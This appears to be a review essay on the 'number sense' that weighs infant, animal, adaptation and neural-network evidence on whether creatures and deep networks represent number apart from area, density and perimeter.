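Suppose a person's estimate of number has a typical error of 20%, and a guess based on area alone has an independent error of 30%. The best combination gives area about 31% of the weight and reduces the error to about 17%. But if a display has unusually large dots, so that the guess based on area is twice the true number, the combined estimate will be about 24% too high. Combining the two makes the person more accurate in ordinary scenes but causes mistakes in the laboratory, where experimenters have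 broken the usual link between area and number. Mice may do something similar when they combine their count of lever presses with the elapsed time.

This answers the question about the queues but doesn't explain all the evidence. People usually overestimate number when dots are larger, but Gebuis and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates were higher when surface area was smaller. Clarke and Beck say that the best use of a cue may differ between contexts. That is true, but neither this point nor a theory with adjustable weights predicts which way the bias will go in a new experiment.

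The congruency evidence counts against invariance, which requires that other attributes have no effect on judgements of number, but it doesn't establish the critics' conclusion that number plays no part in those judgements.

### Infants and small sets of objects

Experiments with infants are an important test of Leibovich and colleagues' claim about development. Most use habituation, in which an infant that has lost interest in one kind of display looks longer at a new one if it notices the change.

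Feigenson, Carey and Spelke (2002), in *Infants' Discrimination of Number vs. Continuous Extent*, reported seven experiments with infants about seven months old. Several used toy animals made of Lego in two sizes, and the front of a large animal had about twice the area of a small one. In the addition task, the experimenter put one small animal on a stage, hid it behind a screen and visibly added a second. The screen then came down to reveal one of two outcomes.

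| What infants saw first | New or wrong number | Other display | Longer looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large animal | Two large (area doubles) | One large (area unchanged) | Two large |
| One large animal | Two small (area unchanged) | One small (area halves) | One small |
| One small animal, then another added | One large (expected area) | Two large (twice the expected area) | Two large |

The infants noticed a new number when area changed with it. When number and area conflicted, they looked longer at the display with the new area. In the last row, they looked longer at a correct sum, apparently because the animals had grown.

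Feigenson and colleagues didn't try to establish which continuous attribute the infants followed. In the second experiment, a small animal had about 0.7 times the perimeter of a large one, so two small animals had about 1.4 times the perimeter of one large animal. Total perimeter therefore changed by a similar proportion in both test displays and can't explain why infants preferred one of them, though area or volume could.

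These experiments are better evidence that infants attend to area than that they can't represent number. In the third experiment, the two test displays differed equally from the earlier ones in area, and only one had a new number. The 16 infants didn't look longer at the display with the new number, but they also showed no renewed interest in the new areas, so the test may have been too weak to detect anything. Two later experiments, with 32 infants in total, also found no preference for the new number.

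Other experiments with small sets have had different results. In *Number versus extent in newborns' spontaneous preference for collections of dots* (2013), Turati, Gava and colleagues found that infants a few days old could tell small sets apart by number when continuous attributes were controlled, and by continuous attributes when number was controlled. *Crossmodal Discrimination of 2 vs. 4 Objects across Touch and Vision* describes an experiment by Starr and colleagues in which six-month-olds watched two rapid streams of pictures, one with a constant number of items and one with a changing number. They looked longer at the changing stream when the numbers were 2 and 4, but not when they were 2 and 3.

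Gebuis and colleagues object to this method because the stream that changes in number can also change more in other ways. In the displays from a similar experiment by Libertus and Brannon, they found that convex hull could vary five times as much in a stream that alternated between 6 and 24 dots as in one with a constant number of dots. For 8 and 16 dots, it varied about one and a half times as much.

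### Eight dots or sixteen

Larger sets are a better test of the approximate number system, because infants can't keep track of so many objects separately. In *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, Xu and Spelke (2000) controlled for different attributes in the habituation and test phases. During habituation, displays of 8 and 16 dots had the same average total area and filled the same space. During the test, all the dots were the same size and the displays had the same density. The 16 infants looked at the new number for 6.2 seconds on average and at the old one for 4.7, and 12 of them looked longer at the new number.

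Xu and Spelke list contour length among the attributes they controlled, but at the dot sizes they report, the 16 dots had a greater total contour length than the 8 because the displays were matched for total area.

| Number in habituation | Average total perimeter | Test with the old number | Test with the new number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dots | 46 cm | 38 cm (18% less) | 75 cm (64% more) |
| 16 dots | 65 cm | 75 cm (15% more) | 38 cm (42% less) |

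The new number thus came with the larger change in perimeter for both groups of infants. This was also true when infants failed to tell 8 from 12, but the change in perimeter was smaller in that comparison, so perimeter could also explain the failure.

However, infants may not be sensitive enough to perimeter for this to matter. Experiments by Cordes, Starr and Brannon suggest that six-month-olds notice a twofold change in number but need a threefold change in total perimeter and a fourfold change in total area. The largest change in perimeter in Xu and Spelke's displays was about 1.7-fold, so if those thresholds apply there, number remains the better explanation. The thresholds also count against the idea that infants start with a sense of area and derive number from it, since we would expect the earlier ability to be more precise.

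Gebuis and colleagues object more generally that infants might combine several attributes or switch between them from one phase to the next. An experiment Wynn and Bloom reported in 1999 is less open to this objection. Five-month-olds watched either two or four groups of three dots move around a screen. They then saw two groups of four dots and four groups of two. Both test displays had eight dots, so total area and perimeter were the same, but infants looked longer at the display with the new number of groups.

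Group size doesn't explain this result either. Infants who had seen two groups preferred the groups of two dots, while those who had seen four groups preferred the groups of four. The experiment suggests that infants can register the number of groups, though it tested only two and four groups.

### Newborns, sounds and shapes

Sounds have no area or convex hull, so these attributes can't help anyone match a picture to a series of sounds. Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009), in *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*, tested 48 infants, two days old on average. Each infant heard two minutes of syllables in runs of a fixed number, such as 4 or 12. While the sounds continued, the infant then saw pictures one at a time, each with 4 or 12 shapes.

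Fifteen of 16 infants looked longer at the pictures that matched the sounds in number. The result was the same with 6 and 18. With 4 and 8, only 11 of 16 looked longer at the matching pictures, which was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07). Newborns therefore seem to need a ratio of about three to one.

Runs of 4 and 12 syllables lasted the same amount of time, and the shapes had the same size and density in both kinds of picture. A picture of 12 covered more area than a picture of 4, but an infant that just liked more area would have preferred the picture of 12 regardless of how many syllables it had heard.

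Leibovich and colleagues doubt that newborns could see the shapes as separate objects. Lourenco, Aulet and colleagues (2017), in *Right idea, wrong magnitude system*, checked this by calculating how finely the pictures alternated between light and dark. The average was 0.5 cycles per degree of visual angle, and the most cluttered parts averaged 1.4. Both are below the newborn limit of about 1.8 to 2, so poor eyesight is not a convincing explanation.

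Leibovich and colleagues also suggest that infants who hear "more" prefer to look at "more". Twelve syllables played in the same time as four come faster, and an infant might match a fast sequence to a picture with more surface. The controls don't exclude this. But each infant heard only one number of syllables, so an infant who heard twelve had no slower sequence in the experiment to compare them with.

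Experiments with older people are more open to that explanation, because participants hear and see many different numbers of items. Gebuis and colleagues suggest that people might estimate each stimulus from the attributes available to the sense that perceives it, and then compare the estimates. Someone could do this by judging whether a sequence was large compared with other sequences and whether an array was large compared with other arrays, much as the people in Balci and Gallistel's experiment matched proportions within two ranges.

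The two sides also disagree about what accuracy to expect. Barth and colleagues found in 2003 that adults compared the number of sounds with the number of dots about as well as they compared two sets of dots. Gebuis and colleagues reply that two of the three ratios were too easy or too hard to reveal a difference, and that at the remaining ratio people did somewhat worse across the senses. Clarke and Beck expect some loss of accuracy across the senses, because people comparing dots with dots can also use area and density. They think it matters more that people can compare across the senses at all.

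The newborn result is hard to explain without number, but it needs more experiments to support it. Izard and colleagues excluded another 50 infants, mostly because they were fussy or fell asleep. Leibovich and colleagues note that only two of six studies of infants aged five to eight months found a preference for matching numbers of sights and sounds. Izard and colleagues suggest that older infants pay more attention to the specific features of each sight and sound, which could obscure the match, but their experiment didn't test this.

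Experiments with fish can test more directly what experience contributes. In a reply to Leibovich and colleagues, Agrillo and Bisazza describe an experiment in which guppies in their first week of life learned to tell two numbers apart with total area and other attributes controlled. Guppies trained on two figures that differed in area by the same ratio didn't learn. If a sense of area had to come first, one would expect the opposite result, though human development may be different.

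### Adapting to number

If someone stares at a waterfall and then looks at the rocks beside it, the rocks seem to drift upwards. This is adaptation, a temporary change in perception after long exposure to an attribute such as motion. Colour and contrast produce it too, so many researchers treat adaptation as a sign that the visual system registers an attribute directly.

Burr and Ross reported in 2008 that people also adapt to number. After staring at a display of many dots for 30 seconds, people underestimated the number of dots in a new display, and after staring at a few dots, they overestimated it. The participants said the new displays looked more or less numerous. There would be less reason to expect this after-effect if people only worked out number afterwards from area and other cues.

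People might have adapted to density instead of number, since a display with more dots in the same space is denser. Clarke and Beck cite later experiments that controlled for density and still found the effect. Arrighi, Togoli and Burr (2014), in *A generalized sense of number*, tested sequences and found that people perceived fewer events after a rapid series of flashes or tones, and more after a slow one. Adapting to tones changed how many flashes people perceived, and adapting to flashes changed how many tones they perceived. Adapting to a sequence also changed how many dots they perceived in a still array. People could have adapted to the rate of the flashes or tones, but a still array has no rate.

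In 2024 Yousif, Clarke and Brannon argued that number adaptation may not exist. Under their "old news" hypothesis, the visual system filters out information that isn't changing. If some dots in a display resemble dots in the previous display and appear in the same places, they register less strongly, and the display seems to have fewer dots. This would explain why a display looks less numerous after one with more dots, but not why it should look more numerous after one with fewer. Yousif, Clarke and Brannon ran eight experiments to compare the old news hypothesis with number adaptation, and concluded that the results favoured theirs.

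Burr, Anobile and Arrighi replied that the evidence for number adaptation remains overwhelming. Frank Durgin, who has long attributed the effect to density, rejected the filtering explanation but agreed that some of the criticisms were serious. Filtering out repeated dots also can't explain an effect of tones on flashes, so proponents of the "old news" hypothesis must either explain Arrighi and colleagues' results another way or show that they are unreliable.

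Clarke and Brannon both defend the number sense elsewhere, so someone can doubt number adaptation without accepting the sense-of-magnitude theory. People could perceive number without adapting to it. The dumbbell effect and the matching of sounds to pictures don't depend on adaptation.

### Perceiving number together with other magnitudes

*Re-Thinking the Number Sense* sets out a "perceptual interdependence" account, which falls between the view that number has a separate system and the view that number is not perceived at all. On this account, the brain represents number but encodes it jointly with magnitudes such as area, density and duration from an early stage of perception. The weight given to number relative to these magnitudes varies with experience, context and attention, and attention can increase it when a task requires.

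Lourenco and colleagues defend a related view, that infants may represent number independently but number remains closely connected to other magnitudes throughout life. In one of their experiments, Arabic numerals shown too briefly to notice still biased people's judgements of total area. A numeral for a larger number doesn't add dots or surface area, so this bias can't come from a confound in the display. They also cite brain scans by Harvey and colleagues in which places that responded more to larger numbers also responded more to larger items.

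Both findings suggest that the brain's representations of number and area overlap. They are weaker evidence that the overlap begins early in perception. The brain has to recognise a numeral before its meaning can affect anything, and a region that looks shared in a brain scan could contain separate groups of neurons.

The interdependence account is mainly an objection to independence in the sense of invariance. On this account, subjects can still judge number above chance when another attribute gives no clue. Number can also dominate in some circumstances, but it does not do so by default, either in infancy or across species. This is consistent with Ferrigno and colleagues' monkeys, which gave number somewhat more weight than area, and with honeybees that followed edge and spatial frequency.

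Gallistel's theory is compatible with some interdependence between number and other magnitudes. If numbers and durations are the same kind of mental magnitude, as Gallistel holds, they could easily influence each other once the brain has formed them. But if a large dot added more to the accumulator than a small one, the count itself would depend on size, and number would not be separable as the theory requires. Experiments that measure bias only in the final judgement can't distinguish between these possibilities.

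## Whether responding to numerosity is representing number

Suppose better experiments settled every dispute about controls, and a pigeon's choices turned out to follow numerosity whatever happened to area, density and circumference. Many researchers would then say that the pigeon represents number. Their reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The pigeon's choices follow numerosity when non-numerical attributes vary or stay constant.
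2. If they do, some state inside the pigeon carries information about numerosity and guides its choices.
3. A state that carries information about numerosity and guides choices represents number.
4. The pigeon therefore represents number.

Philosophers argue mostly about the third premise, which is difficult partly because "number" has several definitions. Samuels and Snyder (2023) point out in *Number Concepts* that researchers usually assume, without argument, that the number two is the collection of all two-membered sets. Philosophers have also defined numbers by their places in a sequence. A pigeon that responds alike to any pair has most of what it needs to represent two if two is just what all pairs share, but if two is defined as what comes after one and before three, the pigeon also needs states that stand in that order.

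### Assessing numerosity without numbers

In *Non-Numerical Methods of Assessing Numerosity and the Existence of the Number Sense*, dos Santos (2023) describes numerosity as a magnitude, like length, and number as a scale for measuring it, like the metre. People can compare the lengths of two windows with a stick, without measuring either in metres. Similarly, to find out whether a room has enough chairs, someone can ask everyone to sit down. If nobody is left standing and no chair is empty, there are as many chairs as people. When a latecomer asks how many attended, the organiser can point at the chairs and say "that many" without giving a number.

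Tallying with beans differs from counting because no single bean gives the size of the set, whereas the last word of a count does. For dos Santos, a method is numerical only if it is precise and uses symbols whose order corresponds to the order of the sizes. Symbols here are signs connected to what they stand for by convention, not by resemblance.

The usual models of the number sense fail this test, as the table shows. Laurence and Margolis's model, in the fourth row, is a small network with a separate symbol for each number up to four.

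| Model | Precise? | Symbolic? | Numerical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One memory slot for each object, up to about four | Yes | No, the filled slots are a tally | No |
| Accumulator | No | No, the level rises with the set | No |
| Accumulator that feeds number-selective neurons | No | Yes | No |
| A separate symbol for each number up to four | Yes | Yes, but the symbols have no order | No |
| Precise accumulator that feeds precise detectors | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it can't explain animals' errors |

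dos Santos compares the unordered symbols to the numbers on buses. A passenger can tell that the 311 and the 305 are different routes but can't infer that either is larger in any way.

Gallistel and Gelman argued that the accumulator satisfies the counting principles. The reply is that the principle of stable order applies to the tags paired with items. In the accumulator, these tags are the cups of liquid, and identical cups have no order. The liquid level isn't a tag because it is the whole tally so far.

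That reply depends on how one divides up the process. Gallistel and Gelman could insist that the tags are the levels, each of which differs from the last. Dos Santos accepts that a precise beaker with marks engraved on its side would be numerical, although the marks don't affect how the water rises and matter only if something reads them. So whether the rat represents number depends on what its brain does with the level, which the counting principles don't cover.

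All of this is compatible with animals representing how many items there are. For dos Santos, that capacity would be a sense of numerosity rather than a number sense, and this distinction could explain why people's scores on dot comparisons correlate only weakly with their arithmetic. But the weak correlation is poor evidence for the distinction, because those scores depend partly on which displays the experimenters use, and that alone would weaken any correlation.

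### A scale, a matcher and a camera

Three simple devices can help to separate what the independence criterion tests from what people mean by a number sense.

Suppose a balance scale has a pointer that indicates the heavier of two trays. If every marble weighs 5 grams, the pointer indicates a tray of 16 marbles over a tray of 8, however the marbles are coloured or spread out. If the 16 marbles weigh 2.5 grams each and the 8 still weigh 5 grams each, both trays hold 40 grams and the pointer indicates neither. The scale therefore fails the independence criterion, but an experimenter who used only identical marbles would not discover this.

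A matcher removes one marble from each tray at a time until one tray is empty, then points to the other tray. The marbles' weight, size and spacing do not affect its choice. It could pair marbles with knocks on a door as easily as with other marbles, so it also passes the transfer test. It never makes a mistake, even when comparing 99 marbles with 100.

Yet nothing inside the matcher stands for 99 or for 100. Its final state indicates that one tray had more marbles, but not how many either tray held. An animal that chooses correctly between two visible displays could in principle work the same way, so such choices support only a weak version of the second premise. Meck and Church's rats provide better support, because they had to compare each signal with signals from earlier days. A matcher could do that only if it kept a pile of pebbles for each remembered signal. Weber's law is also evidence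 against exact matching in animals, since a matcher would distinguish 15 from 16 as easily as 8 from 16.

The third device is a camera with a program that adds one to a register, a small store of binary digits, for each separate object it detects. If the program can detect objects of any size and spacing, the register's contents depend only on numerosity. They are also precise, symbolic and ordered.

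| Device | Independence criterion | Precise and symbolic | Seems to have a number sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale with identical marbles | Fails when the marbles' weight varies | No | No |
| One-to-one matcher | Passes | Precise only | No |
| Camera and register | Passes | Both | Hardly |

The camera is little more than the turnstile introduced at the start. If its register closed the gate of a car park after 50 cars, the count would guide something like a choice, and the third premise would imply that the gate represents number. Some people will accept this, since it doesn't imply that the gate understands anything. Anyone who finds it absurd needs a stricter premise, but precision and symbols don't seem to be the right requirements to add, because the camera would meet them and the rat would not.

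### What the state might represent instead

If the pigeon's internal state doesn't represent number, critics need to explain what it does represent. Núñez, in *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?*, introduces the word "quantical" for the approximate abilities that people share with animals and keeps "numerical" for exact cognition with symbols. Under this distinction, to have the number eight, a subject must treat eight as categorically different from seven, not just as different most of the time. Trained monkeys fall well short of this. In one experiment Núñez cites, a monkey needed more than four months and 20,000 trials to match quantities in the ratio 3:4 with 75% accuracy.

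Núñez mainly disputes the claim that evolution produced a capacity for number. In Núñez's view, arithmetic depends on evolved abilities that are not themselves about number, together with language, symbols and a culture that has some use for exact quantities. Snowboarding similarly depends on an evolved sense of balance, but nobody calls balance an early form of snowboarding. Many cultures have had little use for exact quantities. In a survey of 189 Aboriginal Australian languages, 139 had no number words beyond three or four.

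Some animals do learn symbols. Zanon and colleagues cite chimpanzees that arranged Arabic numerals in ascending order, and crows that responded to a numeral with the matching number of pecks or calls. Núñez can accept such results, because the animals needed long training by humans, which makes the results weak evidence about evolution. But for the same reason, Núñez's argument is mostly about where exact arithmetic came from, and it leaves open what an untrained animal's approximate judgements are about.

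Clarke and Beck discuss a more definite proposal by the philosopher Tyler Burge, who conjectures that animals represent "pure magnitudes." This is his term for what the ancient Greek mathematician Eudoxus's theory of ratios describes. The theory applied both to continuous magnitudes, such as lengths, and to whole numbers. A pure magnitude can be twice another, or the sum of two others, but nothing about it determines whether it is a number of things or an amount of stuff.

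Clarke and Beck object to both proposals on the grounds that a set has a number only relative to a way of dividing it up. The shoes in a closet have a single total weight, but they can be counted as twelve shoes or six pairs. People judge that there are fewer items when lines join the dots in pairs (the dumbbell effect), which suggests that the number sense is sensitive to how a set is divided.

In one experiment, elephants could smell but not see sunflower seeds in two covered buckets. They usually chose the bucket with more seeds, and their accuracy followed Weber's law. The experimenters took this as support for a number sense. Clarke and Beck object that the elephants may have chosen the bucket that smelled stronger. Smell and number would both count as "quantical", so Núñez's term does not make the distinction the experimenters needed.

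This argument works well against Núñez but less well against Burge. The dumbbell effect shows that the system divides a scene into objects before estimating how many there are, but not that it marks the estimate as a number. In Meck and Church's model, the switch works differently for counting and for timing, but the same accumulator level could have come from either. If rats store counts and durations in the same form, that form looks rather like a pure magnitude. Clarke and Beck could answer that a level represents a number whenever counting produced it, but then its content comes from how it was produced and not from anything the rat can read off the level.

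Clarke and Beck also prefer number because, unlike pure magnitudes and "quanticals", it already has a place in science. Brown, in *Positing numerosities may be metaphysically extravagant; positing representation of numerosities is not*, rejects the assumption that whatever a mind represents must appear in a scientific inventory of the world. Without that assumption, the evidence is compatible with many contents besides number.

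### The argument from imprecision

A more common objection is that the number sense is too imprecise to represent numbers. It responds to 23 items much as it does to 22, whereas 23 is exactly one more than 22. Clarke and Beck reply that something exact can be represented imprecisely. A person's weight is exact, but someone can represent the same weight precisely, as 240 pounds, or roughly, as that of an American football linebacker.

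The objection needs another assumption, perhaps that a mind can represent something only if it is sensitive to all of that thing's essential properties. That assumption is false, since people could think about water before anyone knew it was H₂O. It is more plausible that a mind must be sensitive to at least one essential property, but the number sense meets this requirement if it responds to how a scene divides into objects.

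The psychologist Susan Carey sharpens the objection, arguing that the number sense does not register the difference between eight and nine at all. Clarke and Beck reply, following Justin Halberda, that accuracy declines smoothly, with no cut-off. Under scalar variability, if the noise is 20% of each number, a subject comparing 8 with 9 will be right about 66% of the time. For 999 against 1,000 the figure is 50.14%, so the information is there in principle, but no animal could use it. An experimenter would need roughly half a million trials to tell that performance from guessing.

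dos Santos accepts that an imprecise system can represent an exact magnitude. The disagreement is about which magnitude. If number is a scale and an exact one, then an imprecise system isn't using it, just as a person who judges a window's length by eye isn't using metres. Clarke and Beck had complained of a double standard, because nobody says that people perceive "distancosity" when they judge distance imprecisely. *Numerosities are not ersatz numbers* (2021), which dos Santos wrote with Catarina Dutilh Novaes, has an answer to this. Numerosity corresponds to distance, and number to the metre, so the two cases receive the same treatment.

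These philosophers disagree largely over a word. Both sides accept that animals may represent how many things there are, and that they do so differently from people who count. Clarke and Beck insist that the disagreement is about more than a word, and cite the elephants. But a researcher who defines numerosity as the number of items in a set can distinguish the number of seeds from their smell just as well as Clarke and Beck can.

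### Ordering, adding and subtracting

The count in the camera's register seems unlike a number sense partly because so little is done with it. Gallistel's second condition supplies some of what is missing by requiring a brain to perform operations on numerosities that mirror arithmetic. Suppose two cameras count the cars in two car parks, and a circuit adds the counts and compares the sum with the number of tickets sold. The circuit works only because it uses the contents of the registers as numbers.

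A system can satisfy the condition about arithmetic without representing number. If someone tips two trays of identical marbles into one pan, the scale gives the sum of the two trays' readings, and its readings can put any set of trays in order, but it is measuring weight. An animal has to meet both of Gallistel's conditions at once, so experiments on arithmetic need the same controls as experiments on simple choice.

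The evidence for ordering is the strongest. Brannon and Terrace's monkeys could order numbers outside the range on which they had trained. A monkey that had only a separate, unordered label for each number could not have done this. So the monkeys meet one of dos Santos's requirements, that the order of internal states match the order of sizes.

Addition is harder to demonstrate. In 1987 Duane Rumbaugh and colleagues let two chimpanzees choose between trays that each held two piles of chocolate pieces. One tray might have piles of four and three, and the other piles of five and one. The chimpanzees took the tray with the larger total on more than 90% of trials. They can't simply have gone for the largest single pile, which in this example is on the wrong tray. But seven pieces are also more chocolate than six, and a chimpanzee might have seen each tray as one spread of food without adding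 anything. *Assessing quantity combination and dissociation in giraffes* reserves "numerical discrimination" for cases where experimenters have controlled for continuous quantities such as mass and volume. By that standard, the chimpanzees showed only that they could judge amounts.

*Distinct early-life mechanisms of quantity discrimination in domestic chicks* credits chicks with simple arithmetic. In a 2009 experiment by Rugani's group, chicks that had grown up with five identical objects watched them disappear behind two screens. Some of the objects then moved, one at a time, from one screen to the other. The chicks went to the screen that hid more objects at the end. They never saw either final group as a whole, so they must have kept some kind of running record. But with identical objects, that record could have been of total amount, or of where each object had gone, rather than number.

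The case closest to Gallistel's theory is subtraction in pigeons, which Elizabeth Brannon and colleagues, including Gallistel, reported in 2001. Pigeons pecked to produce flashes of light and got food after a certain number of flashes. Partway through a trial, the bird could choose between two keys. One always required a fixed number of further flashes, while the other required a larger starting number minus the flashes already produced. To get food sooner, the bird had to compare the fixed number with the result of that subtraction.

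The design also tests how the magnitudes in a pigeon's brain grow with number. Let the starting number be *N*, the fixed number *S* and the flashes so far *k*. The bird should switch keys when the remainder equals the fixed number:

*N* − *k* = *S*, so *k* = *N* − *S*

If the bird's magnitudes grow in direct proportion to number, it should switch after 4 flashes with 8 and 4, and after 8 flashes with 16 and 8. If they grow with the logarithm of number and the bird subtracts those logarithms, it should switch when log *N* − log *k* = log *S*, where *N* is the first number in each pair, *S* is the second and *k* is the number of flashes so far. This gives *k* = *N*/*S*, which is 2 flashes for both pairs. Brannon and colleagues found that the birds' choices fitted the first prediction, and concluded that the magnitudes grow in direct proportion to number.

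This matters for Gallistel's second condition because an animal can't add numbers by adding their logarithms, since log 3 plus log 4 is log 12, not log 7. Lorenzi and colleagues' conclusion that number-selective neurons follow a logarithmic scale is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain adds numbers by combining the levels that represent them, unless it adds at some other stage. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene also questioned the pigeon experiment, arguing that birds with a logarithmic scale could have learned from their rewards when to switch, without subtracting.

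Even if the pigeons did subtract, their method wouldn't be numerical in dos Santos's sense, because pouring liquid out of a beaker is also subtraction, without symbols or precision. Subtraction would establish that the level does more than trigger a response, unlike the camera's register. But it wouldn't count against Burge. Brannon and colleagues adapted their design from one in which animals compared a fixed delay with the time left in a longer one. If pigeons can subtract both flashes and seconds, subtraction alone can't show which of the two an internal state represents.

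### Real or rational numbers

Researchers who agree that animals represent numbers still disagree about which numbers. Gallistel and Gelman argue for the real numbers on the grounds that the brain represents number with the same continuous quantity it uses for duration.

Clarke and Beck reply that a representation needn't resemble what it represents. The written sign "√2" is a discrete mark for an irrational number, and a computer represents zeros and ones with continuous voltages. They add that nobody has found behaviour that depends on an irrational number. Weber's law doesn't require a continuous quantity either, because a count of active neurons with the right kind of noise could produce it.

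They propose that the number sense represents whole numbers and the ratios between them, which are rational numbers such as 3.5. They cite an experiment by McCrink and Wynn in which six-month-olds saw many displays of blue pellets and yellow shapes. The totals varied, but the ratio was always 4:1. The infants looked longer when the ratio changed to 2:1. Infants could not tell 3:1 from 2:1, just as they could not tell 8 dots from 12.

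In another experiment, by Denison and Xu, infants of 10 to 12 months saw two jars of pink and black lollipops. An experimenter took one lollipop from each jar without letting the infant see its colour.

| Jar | Pink | Black | Chance of pink |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Second | 24 | 96 | 20% |

Infants who preferred pink went to the lollipop from the first jar, although the second jar held more pink ones. They could have compared areas of colour instead of numbers, as Clarke and Beck concede. McCrink and Wynn did control for area, and similar experiments suggest that monkeys and apes have the ability too.

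These results are good evidence that infants respond to proportions. They are less clearly evidence that infants represent rational numbers in particular, because ratios can also be irrational, as in Eudoxus's theory. Ordinary discrimination tests can't separate the two possibilities, because some rational numbers are so close to √2 that a subject with any perceptual noise would confuse them with it. Clarke and Beck suggest looking at computations instead, for example at whether the number sense is ever used to calculate square roots. They note that even then it might be using rational approximations.

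Gallistel has since also come to hold that brains represent rational numbers, but for different reasons. In *The approximate number system represents magnitude and precision* (2021), he argues that numbers are symbols that obey the rules of arithmetic, and that brains, including those of insects, store rational numbers as a significand and an exponent, much as scientific notation writes 3,500 as 3.5 × 10³. Any code with a limited number of digits can express only rational numbers. The digits can also convey precision, since 3.50 × 10³ is more exact than 3.5 × 10³.

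If brains work this way, they have the symbols that dos Santos says the accumulator lacks, and the disagreement is then about what is in the brain. But the proposal is hard to reconcile with Gallistel's earlier argument that animals' errors are evidence of a continuous quantity rather than digits. If brains stored digits, the errors would need another source, such as having too few digits to distinguish 15 from 16.

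## Representations of number inside neural networks

Researchers can record from only a small fraction of a pigeon's neurons, which is partly why it is hard to tell whether its brain stores numbers as levels or as digits. In an artificial network they can record from every unit, even in one that has never had to choose between two displays.

### Where network researchers got the criterion

The reference lists of papers on number in neural networks suggest that their tests came from recordings of single neurons in monkeys and humans. The tests also look like a direct application of Gallistel's idea that number should be separable from the properties of the items, but Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, cite nothing by Gallistel. They introduced the test that later papers mostly copy or criticize, and they credit it to the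 single-neuron recordings. Nieder had worked on the monkey experiment of 2002, and Viswanathan had recorded from monkeys that never needed to notice number, so they were applying a method from their own animal research.

*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020), the main criticism of the 2019 result, doesn't cite Gallistel either. Nor does *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Cho and colleagues borrowed an idea from an experiment on children by Karina Hamamouche and Sara Cordes. Cordes had earlier worked with Gallistel, but the experiment was about proportions.

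*An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* (Zorzi and Testolin, 2017) cites Gallistel and Gelman for scalar variability and for the view that number representations are innate. It also compares some of its network's units to Meck and Church's accumulator. But its first test for number units comes from Zorzi's earlier work with Ivilin Stoianov, and its second from Viswanathan and Nieder's work with monkeys.

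Gallistel may still have influenced this work indirectly, through the animal research, but the criterion changed. Gallistel's test was immediate transfer to new kinds of item or to another sense, whereas the test that came from neuron recordings compares several sets of dot displays. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that their network handles only items shown at the same time and leave sequences to future work.

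### Units that followed number but not area

In 2012 Stoianov and Zorzi trained a network on 51,200 small black images, each with up to 32 white rectangles. The images covered every combination of 32 numbers of rectangles and eight total areas. Lorenzi and colleagues explain that a network of this kind learns to reconstruct its input, not to classify it, so the images didn't need to be labeled with the number of rectangles. After training, some units responded to number and others to size.

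To sort the units, the researchers fitted an equation to each one's activity. Wever and Runia (2018), who reused the method, write it as

activity = β₁ log *N* + β₂ log *A* + error

where *N* is the number of items and *A* their total area. A unit counted as a numerosity detector if the equation explained at least 10% of the variation in its activity and β₂ was between −0.1 and 0.1. Its activity rose or fell steadily with number, more like the level in an accumulator than like a neuron that prefers one number.

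This rule allows a small influence of area, so it is closer to the dominance standard than to invariance. It covers no other attribute, and may not exclude units that respond to total perimeter. For identical items, total perimeter is proportional to √(*NA*), so a unit that followed its logarithm would give log *N* and log *A* equal weight. But in their version of the test, Zorzi and Testolin rescaled all the variables to run from 0 to 1, and number varied 32-fold while area varied only 2.3-fold. After rescaling, the unit's weight for area would be about a quarter of its weight for number. A perimeter unit with a β₁ of 0.3 would have a β₂ of about 0.07, and could be classified as a numerosity detector.

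The count of number units in a network also depends on the test used to identify them. Zorzi and Testolin applied both their tests, the equation and the rule from monkey research, to one network with 400 units in the layer of interest. Before training, the equation picked out 23 units and the rule picked out 108. After training, the counts were 62 and 135.

Wever and Runia looked for similar units in a network that had learned to compress and rebuild photographs. They had to lower the threshold from 10% of the variation to 5%, and then found that one or two of the 180 internal values responded to number or to area. The equation explained only about 6% of the variation in those values.

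### Three sets of displays

Nasr and colleagues used a network that had learned to sort about 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 object categories. They removed the part that assigns the category and gave the rest of the network three sets of images showing 1 to 30 items.

| Set | Items | Equal for all numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Circles | Approximate dot size |
| First control | Circles | Total area and density |
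| Second control | Circles, ellipses, rectangles and triangles | Convex hull (above four items) |

Each of the three stimulus sets had seven images for each of 16 numbers, making 336 images altogether. For every unit in the final layer, the researchers used an analysis of variance to separate the effects of number, stimulus set, and their interaction on the unit's activity. An interaction means that number affects the unit differently in different sets. A unit counted as number-selective if number had a significant effect (*p* < 0.01) and neither the set nor the interaction did.

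Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) passed. Nasr and colleagues note that this is close to the share of number neurons in monkeys and crows without number training. Each unit responded most to one number and less to numbers further away, and the responses were more symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, as in real neurons. About a third of the selective units preferred either 1 or 30, the two ends of the range. Zorzi and Testolin caution that such a unit's response may simply fall or rise with number.

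None of the three stimulus sets holds total perimeter constant across numerosities, but the test for an interaction between numerosity and stimulus set should still detect a unit that responds to perimeter. The standard dots had a radius of about 7 pixels, so total perimeter was about 44 pixels for one dot and 1,320 for thirty. In the first control set, where the dots always covered 1,200 pixels, total perimeter rose from about 123 pixels to 673. A unit that responds to perimeter would therefore respond more to the control set below about eight dots and more to the standard set above that. The design is better than its list of controls suggests, provided that there are enough images to detect such differences.

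### More images, fewer units

Zhang and Wu repeated the analysis with 5 to 100 images for each combination of number and set. The share of number-selective units fell to about 2% with 20 images and to zero with 80.

One proposed explanation is the mismatch between a few hundred images and tens of thousands of units. That can't be the whole explanation, because the analysis tests each unit separately. If the units responded to neither number nor stimulus set, about 1% would pass the test by chance, however many units there were. More images should also make a real effect of number easier to detect. So if units drop out as images are added, the added images must also be making effects of the stimulus set detectable.

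Suppose a unit's average responses to two sets differ by a fifth of the standard deviation of its responses to comparable images. A direct comparison of the two sets at the same threshold (*p* < 0.01) would detect the difference about 14% of the time with 7 images per combination, 48% with 20, and 99% with 80. The original rule treats a failure to find an effect as proof that there is none, which is the same mistake as concluding that people are unbiased after too few trials.

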